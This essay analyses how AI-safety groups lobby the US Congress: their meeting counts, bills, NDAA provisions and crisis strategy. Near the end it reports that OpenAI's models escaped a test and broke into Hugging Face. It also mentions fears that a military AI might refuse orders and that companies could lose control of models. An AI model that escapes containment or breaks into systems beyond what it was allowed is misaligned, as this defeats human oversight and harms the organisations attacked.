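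García Martínez attributes part of her campaign's growth in Britain to sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate, and to the visible speed of AI's progress. Both coincided with her briefings, so her figures can't show how many politicians the briefings alone would have persuaded to sign.

Requests for a pause have also become less strange in Washington. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a new proposal in Congress to pause AI. A staffer who had never heard of a pause in 2024 might now have a proposal on her desk and constituents asking about it. But the proposal and the poll don't show how a typical office would receive the request today, because a single member can introduce a bill and voters can answer a poll question without committing to anything.

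### Differences between the parties

Members of both parties now worry about AI, but often about different things. At the April roundtable, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, criticised the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran and asked about energy use and the climate. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a military AI system might refuse a lethal order. Concern about catastrophe was not confined to one party, since Crane, who asked about destruction, is a Republican and Frost, who gave a warning, is a Democrat.

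*What Washington Says About AGI* examined members' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It found that roughly 20 members, fewer than 4 per cent of Congress, took the prospect seriously. Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were also concerned about safety, while Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, did not discuss existential risk. These three can't represent their parties, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had co-written an AI testing bill with Blumenthal.

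Nearly everyone at Sanders's September briefing with Geoffrey Hinton was a Democrat, but Republicans may have been avoiding Sanders rather than the subject.

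## What the meeting counts measure and what the meetings led to

Safety groups mostly describe their work in Congress to donors and supporters by reporting how many meetings they had. This number is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because each group counts something slightly different and a busy month of meetings may not change any law.

### The published counts

Orpheus and the interviewer, hath, estimate that Orpheus had about 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in 2023, although hath at one point says 60 to 80. Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings and 20 events for CAIP in its first 23 months. PauseAI US had one lobbyist in Washington from August 2024. By late 2024 he had spoken with 16 offices and hoped to reach more than 50 others in the next six months.

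In five months, ControlAI's American team, which was one person for most of that time, briefed 18 members and more than 90 offices. ControlAI's website later listed "100+ briefings" since mid-2025. The New Jersey participant in PauseAI US's April 2026 fly-in wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that Felix De Simone had arranged meetings for at least 60 people.

| Group | Period | People doing the work | Count | Unit |
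|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus, then at the Center for AI Safety | May and June 2023 | 1 | 50 to 70 | Meetings with staffers |
| CAIP | June 2023 to May 2025 | About 6 full-time on average | 406 | Congressional meetings |
| CAIP | June 2023 to May 2025 | About 6 full-time on average | 20 | Events |
| PauseAI US | August to late 2024 | 1 | 16 | Offices |
| ControlAI | Five months to spring 2026 | About 1 | 18 | Members |
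| ControlAI | Five months to spring 2026 | About 1 | Over 90 | Offices |
| ControlAI | From mid-2025 | Not given | Over 100 | Briefings |
| PauseAI US | 13 and 14 April 2026 | Volunteers | At least 60 | People with meetings |

All these figures come from the groups or their supporters. Nobody can check them against the quarterly lobbying reports, which name only the chambers a group contacted and don't count meetings. For the same reason, the AI Policy Network is missing from the table even though it listed six lobbyists in early 2026.

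The total for the New Jersey participant's two days in Washington depends on what a group counts. It could record five offices, four meetings (one office had nobody free), five or more staffers, or one member of Congress, Veronica Escobar, who stopped in to say hello. Several other volunteers came with him to Senator Andy Kim's office, so that meeting would have been counted several times if each of them had reported it separately.

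ControlAI's website reports what seems to be the same number as "100+ briefings" in one place and as over 100 members and staff briefed in another. The number of briefings can be lower than the number of people briefed if several people attend one session, or higher if the same person is briefed more than once. The figure may be the 18 members plus the 90 offices, which makes 108, but ControlAI doesn't explain it. It is also unclear how fast the total is growing. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, already gave a figure of "90+" congressional offices in March.

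Meeting counts also include repeat visits. CAIP's 406 meetings could have been with 406 different people, or with about 53 people whom its staff saw every quarter. Regular meetings with fewer people might well be more useful. Different groups must have visited many of the same offices too, so adding up the table's counts wouldn't show how much of Congress has heard the case.

A more informative count would separate meetings with members from meetings with staff, and first meetings from later ones. ControlAI's British team came close to this when García Martínez counted only introductory briefings and gave separate figures for those with parliamentarians and those with staff alone.

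### How many people CAIP could have met every quarter

The 406 meetings don't easily fit Green-Lowe's claim that CAIP saw most congressional AI policy staff about once a quarter. Over 23 months, they average about 53 a quarter. If each of the 535 members has one staffer who covers AI, "most" would mean at least 268 people, about five times that number. Including committee staff would widen the gap.

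CAIP may have been much busier towards the end, after it reached its full size in January 2025. If its two lobbyists held 268 meetings in the first three months of that year, or about ten a week each, that would leave 138 for the other 20 months. Fewer than seven meetings a month would be very few for a group that had employed professional lobbyists since the winter of 2023.

Green-Lowe probably meant a shorter list of people for whom AI was a real part of the job. With 53 meetings a quarter, CAIP could have met most of the people on a list of about 100, and focusing on them would be sensible for two lobbyists. But a donor who read his sentence quickly would have pictured a group several times larger.

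### Why more meetings need not mean more influence

Meetings per person is a misleading measure of how productive each group was. Orpheus, working alone, held about 30 meetings a month, while CAIP averaged 18 with about six people, or three each, which makes Orpheus look ten times as productive. But most of CAIP's staff had other duties, such as writing the model bill or running events, and a third meeting with a committee lawyer is harder to get than a first one with whichever staffer answers an email.

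Membership organisations outside AI can also get many meetings in a day. APS News' *At APS' Congressional Visits Day, small moments lead to big breakthroughs* (2026) reports that more than 120 members of the American Physical Society formed 25 teams and held more than 130 congressional meetings on 4 February 2026, almost a third of CAIP's total for two years. The Population Association of America's *50 Meetings in One Impactful Day!* (2026) reports that five weeks later a small delegation of population researchers from ten states visited 50 offices. Congress hears from such delegations constantly, and nobody expects it to do what each of them asks.

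Meetings with members of Congress are scarcer than meetings with their staff. ControlAI had 18 in five months, or fewer than four a month. In Canada and Germany, where it had one staffer each, the number of lawmakers it had briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months, according to Andrea. That is at least 12 a month for each staffer. ControlAI believes its growth abroad shows that the method will work anywhere with more staff. The American figures support this less well, since a new hire in Washington will mostly meet congressional staff.

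### What became of CAIP's proposals

The three congressional offices that accepted CAIP's edits all belonged to fairly senior members with influence over AI policy. According to Green-Lowe, CAIP suggested changes such as strengthening a safety office's powers, keeping safety officials financially independent, and giving new powers to an agency able to use them. Such details can decide whether a law works, and a busy staffer might easily miss them.

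None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024 and passed very little. This is a fair excuse, since most bills fail in any Congress. But CAIP's best result was better wording in these bills, which will have no effect unless a later Congress takes them up again.

CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and the House science committee linked to several of those endorsements. The links show that the committee considered CAIP respectable enough to cite. An endorsement comes after a member has decided to write a bill, so it can't show that CAIP influenced that decision.

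A letter from Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, is easier to examine. CAIP endorsed him for Congress after he pledged to promote AI safety. He later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask how they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe noticed that some of the letter's language resembled CAIP's questionnaire for candidates, which anyone with both documents can check. If Green-Lowe was right, CAIP got a member of Congress to press the companies in public, but through an election endorsement, and the companies could ignore the letter.

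In its last attempt to influence legislation, CAIP submitted 15 proposals to the offices that had asked it for additions to the 2026 defence and spending bills. It closed while Congress was still working on the bills, so its lobbyists could no longer follow up on the proposals.

The defence bill, the 2026 NDAA, became law in December 2025. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, described its main AI provisions. Kraus had written CAIP's newsletter, so he was better placed than most people to recognise its ideas, but he did not trace any provision to CAIP or to another group. The provisions closest to its concerns were:

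- a steering committee of senior defence officials to forecast the development of AI, including AGI, and to plan for its risks;
- a framework for testing and assessing all the Defense Department's major AI systems;
- security standards that the department will write into relevant contracts with suppliers;
- guidance from the National Security Agency on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

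These measures apply to defence and intelligence agencies, and the security standards also apply to their suppliers. None of them requires a company to submit a frontier model to an audit before releasing it, which was the central requirement of CAIP's model bill. An earlier draft of the NDAA defined AGI, but the final text does not.

CAIP may still have contributed, because a staffer who received one of its proposals in May could have kept working on it after the group closed. But a resemblance between its proposals and the 2026 NDAA would not prove this. *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, from the ETO at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 37 sections about AI in the act. With 15 proposals and 37 sections, a few would probably look alike even if no congressional office had read CAIP's submissions.

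Other groups' lists of successes need the same caution. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* uses "wins" to mean provisions that the group considers good policy, but a reader could easily think the group had secured them.

### After a provision becomes law

Agencies can carry out a law in ways that its supporters did not expect. The Defense Department has to apply the new safety provisions, but its AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus therefore thought the department might use the assessment framework with less concern for safety than the law's text suggests.

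The steering committee could also achieve little if nobody in Congress pays attention to it. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that even one member with a lasting interest could help keep the committee high among the department's many priorities. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. The topics he suggested were about competition with China, so the committee might spend more time on that than on loss of control.

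Asking one member of Congress to send a letter is a promising approach for a small group, because it is a far easier request than a new law and few other lobbyists are likely to compete for that member's attention on the subject.

### A provision that Congress left out

Safety groups can point to a clearer result in the absence of a federal override of state AI laws from the 2026 NDAA. Supporters of an override had wanted to attach it to the bill, but in December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, announced that it would not be included. An attempt to put a similar measure into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large Republican budget law, had failed earlier that year.

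Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation had both campaigned against the override. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credited a much larger coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers with getting it dropped. He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation and had good reason to stress its part, so his account is more believable because he credited the wider coalition.

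The measure had so many opponents that it might have failed even if any one group had not taken part. Blocking it was also easier than passing a law would have been. The leaders who manage a defence bill want it to pass on time, so they have reason to drop an item that divides their own party. This would also make it harder for a safety group to attach a controversial rule of its own.

### Encode and the nuclear weapons provision

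Encode's best-known claim to have changed federal law concerns Section 1638 of the 2025 NDAA, on AI and nuclear weapons. In its press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode said it had "helped develop key aspects" of the provision, worked with armed services committee offices and led a coalition that included former defence officials, arms control experts and AI researchers. On its website, Encode makes the stronger claim that it led experts "to develop and pass" the country's first policy on the subject.

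The text of the law is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, from the same Georgetown project. The first half is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force. In it, Congress says that AI can improve early warning and communications, but that the armed forces must take particular care not to put strategic weapons at risk.

The second half is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. The section contains no deadline, penalty or duty to report to Congress.

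Encode has described this as requiring positive human action by the President before any nuclear launch. That is stronger than the text, which treats human action in carrying out the President's decision as an existing principle and directs the government not to let AI weaken it. The Center for AI Policy made a similar mistake in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, where it wrote that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", a phrase that isn't in the section.

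The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) compared the versions of the bill. The House version already declared a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear decisions, while the Senate version had nothing similar. The final bill kept the House provision but replaced "human in the loop" with "positive human actions". The centre's summary does not mention Encode, but it lists the changes without saying who asked for them, so the omission is not evidence against the group.

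Ted Lieu, one of the three members of Congress Encode thanked for championing the provision, had already proposed a bipartisan amendment on human control of nuclear launches. Kasperowicz, in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*, reported that senior military leaders said they were already following the principle.

Encode probably helped. Its account includes details that the members it named could easily have denied, and a coalition with former defence officials may have reassured negotiators from the Senate, which had no provision of its own. But the members it worked with already wanted a law of this kind, and the Pentagon had little reason to resist one. Encode's original claim, that it helped develop parts of the provision, is easier to believe than its later claim about passing it.

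### Public acts by members after a briefing

ControlAI's page on its American work does not name the 18 members of Congress it briefed, so outsiders can't readily check what those members did afterwards. In Britain, politicians who support ControlAI's campaign sign a public statement. For the United States, ControlAI mainly publishes the number of briefings it has held and the number of messages constituents have sent, which had passed 195,000.

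The message count is much higher than the number of people who wrote. In early 2026 Andrea reported that more than 30,000 people had sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or about five each. A citizen with one representative and two senators can reasonably write to all three, but an office that gets several messages from the same person will not treat them as several voters.

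The proposal closest to ControlAI's request came from Bernie Sanders, who announced a bill on 3 September 2026 for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development. The bill would also direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, cosponsored it. Sanders had not yet released the full text.

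ControlAI had spent more than a year asking members for much the same thing, and it may have briefed Sanders or his staff. Axios did not mention ControlAI or any other lobbying group. Sanders pointed to the Hugging Face attack and to the companies' admissions that they might lose control of their models. He also opposes new data centres, a cause ControlAI declines to support, so he was not simply repeating its message.

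Influence is a little easier to trace when it happens in public. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes members responding to Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network at a House hearing. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, referred to his testimony that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats and asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of such a system. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

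A private meeting leaves no such record. Even with a record, it is uncertain whether Beall changed anyone's mind, since Tokuda may have held the same view before the hearing. Judging that would require knowing what members had said beforehand.

*What Washington Says About AGI* provides a rough starting point. It used the AI model Claude to search for members' statements and found nothing substantial about AI from 151 of them, or 28 per cent of Congress, by January 2026. If one of those 151 met with ControlAI and then called for a ban, that would be better evidence of influence than another speech by Sanders. The search probably missed some statements, so anyone using it this way would have to check each member by hand.

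### Lobbying as help for allies

Richard Hall, a political scientist, and Alan Deardorff, an economist, argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than changing legislators' minds. Lobbyists do this by providing research, political intelligence and labour that the legislators' offices lack.

In their model, a legislator cares about progress on more than one policy but has limited staff time. Suppose a member wants both an AI testing law and a new rural hospital, and preparing a testing amendment would take her office 40 hours. If a safety group brings a sound draft and a list of likely supporters, the amendment might take ten. She can now do more on AI without giving up on the hospital. A colleague with no interest in AI testing gains nothing from the draft, because he wouldn't have spent any hours on the amendment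 anyway.

It follows that lobbyists should concentrate on legislators who already agree with them, and that lobbying should change how hard those legislators work more than how anyone votes. Several of the safety groups' better results fit this pattern. CAIP improved bills that other people had chosen to write. The three senators at Encode's event on sexual deepfakes had introduced the bills it was promoting. They didn't need persuading, but an audience and a victim willing to speak could help them.

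The theory also suggests that Orpheus was right to give the most weight to the few committed staffers he found. A group that followed it strictly would stop trying to cover all of Congress and spend most of its time on perhaps 20 offices.

ControlAI could object that this assumes it already has allies in Congress. Hall and Deardorff take legislators' goals as given, but ControlAI often meets lawmakers who have never heard that superintelligence might be dangerous and who need to hear it before they can become allies. The two approaches may suit different stages of a campaign, with broad briefings first to find the few lawmakers who care, then practical help for them. The risk is that a group keeps holding first meetings because they produce the best numbers.

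The theory also explains why claims of influence are often overstated. If lobbyists mostly spend time with friendly offices, those offices will do more for the cause than others, even if the lobbying has no effect. A group that briefs 50 sympathetic members and sees ten of them speak out can't assume that the briefings caused them to.

### What experiments can add

Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who receives the contact. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran the experiment closest to the groups' work in Washington, and found that congressional offices gave known donors far better access to senior people. The experiment measured who from the office came to the meeting, but not what the office did about the visitors' request. It is still a good reason to ask whom a group met as well as how often.

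Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested the effect of briefings in field experiments in a state legislature. Legislators randomly chosen to receive policy information about particular bills were more likely to cosponsor them. He also found signs that briefed legislators influenced close colleagues who had not been briefed. This is encouraging for ControlAI, which expects each supporter to make the next one easier to win.

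In a New Mexico experiment, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a proposed tax rebate and gave half the members of the state House the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Safety groups often cite national polls in meetings, and this result suggests that a poll of the member's own district might be more persuasive.

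Information can therefore change what legislators do, at least in favourable conditions. The experiments concerned bills that were before the legislature, and state legislators have few staff to advise them. A congressional aide who hears about superintelligence for 30 minutes, with no vote coming up, may react differently. The source also matters, since a legislator may trust a neutral briefing more than one from a group that wants something.

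A safety group could test the effect of its briefings by choosing at random which offices to approach first, but it would need a large sample. If briefings doubled the share of members who take AGI seriously from about 4 to 8 per cent, a group that compared 90 briefed offices with 90 others would expect about seven such members against four, a difference that chance often produces. Even if it briefed half of Congress, it would expect about 21 against 11 in the other half, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

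A group would do better to measure outcomes that are more common than a new law, such as whether an office sends someone to the next panel or agrees to a second meeting. Those matter less, but they occur often enough to compare. A group might also dislike letting chance decide whether it meets with a promising office, particularly when its funding depends on showing donors a quick success.

### Preparing for a crisis

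CAIP responded to the lack of results by arguing that its relationships would be useful later. Green-Lowe thought Congress would act on catastrophic risk after either years of grassroots organising or a sudden shock, such as an AI disaster small enough for normal government to continue. He admitted that a movement strong enough to set Congress's agenda was many years away, if it was possible at all. He thought CAIP was more likely to keep roughly the influence it had and use it to improve whatever Congress passed after a crisis.

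He gave three precedents. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Patriot Act, the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Covid pandemic led to record welfare payments. Each of these responses would have been hard to imagine a short time before.

These examples show that a crisis can make large laws possible. CAIP also needed to show that small outside groups with good contacts shaped those laws, and the examples don't establish this. They also leave out disasters after which Congress did little. The Patriot Act is an awkward model too, because its critics think Congress gave the government too much power in a hurry. Green-Lowe wanted Congress to set limited emergency powers in advance, partly because he worried that frightened officials might otherwise overreact and, for example, nationalise the whole industry over a minor threat.

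Something like his warning shot came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Members responded with a bill within days. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act by 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause a catastrophe, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

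CAIP's model bill had also included emergency powers for the government. The resemblance supports Green-Lowe's belief that Congress would turn to such ideas after a shock, and the speed suggests that somebody had thought about the subject beforehand. But CAIP had been closed for about a year, and many people who worry about loss of control would think of an emergency shutdown without its help. Lieu had been interested in AI risk since at least 2023, so he was the kind of ally Hall and Deardorff would expect to act first.

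The year's events gave less support to the claim that relationships built in calm times will still be there when they are needed. CAIP's lobbyists had spent two years getting to know staffers, but the group closed 14 months before the break-in. Its former employees may have stayed friends with some staffers, but a legislative director who wants a draft that week can get only limited help from a friend who has changed jobs. Many of the staffers had probably changed jobs too. A strategy of waiting for a crisis needs donors who will pay for years of meetings without visible results, and CAIP's donors stopped funding it after two years.

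After a crisis, safety groups also face more competition from other lobbyists. In September OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident, began pressing Congress for mandatory national safety rules. IAPP reported that the company's strategy also included supporting state legislation, agreeing standards with other leading laboratories, and building global standards even if this slowed progress. OpenAI may sincerely want such rules, but it will also want rules it can accept. Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists working on AI had grown by nearly 170 per cent in three years, and that most of them represented corporate interests. A congressional office looking for legislative text in July 2026 had far more people to call than in spring 2023.

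Some results came without a disaster. Congress approved the nuclear provision and the defence department's steering committee before the events of 2026, and no disaster prompted it to drop the override of state laws. It made all three decisions through the annual defence bill, where a small group that knows the right committee staff can sometimes get a modest measure included or help to keep a bad one out. A law that binds AI companies is much harder to pass, and Green-Lowe may have been right that meetings alone would not be enough for that.
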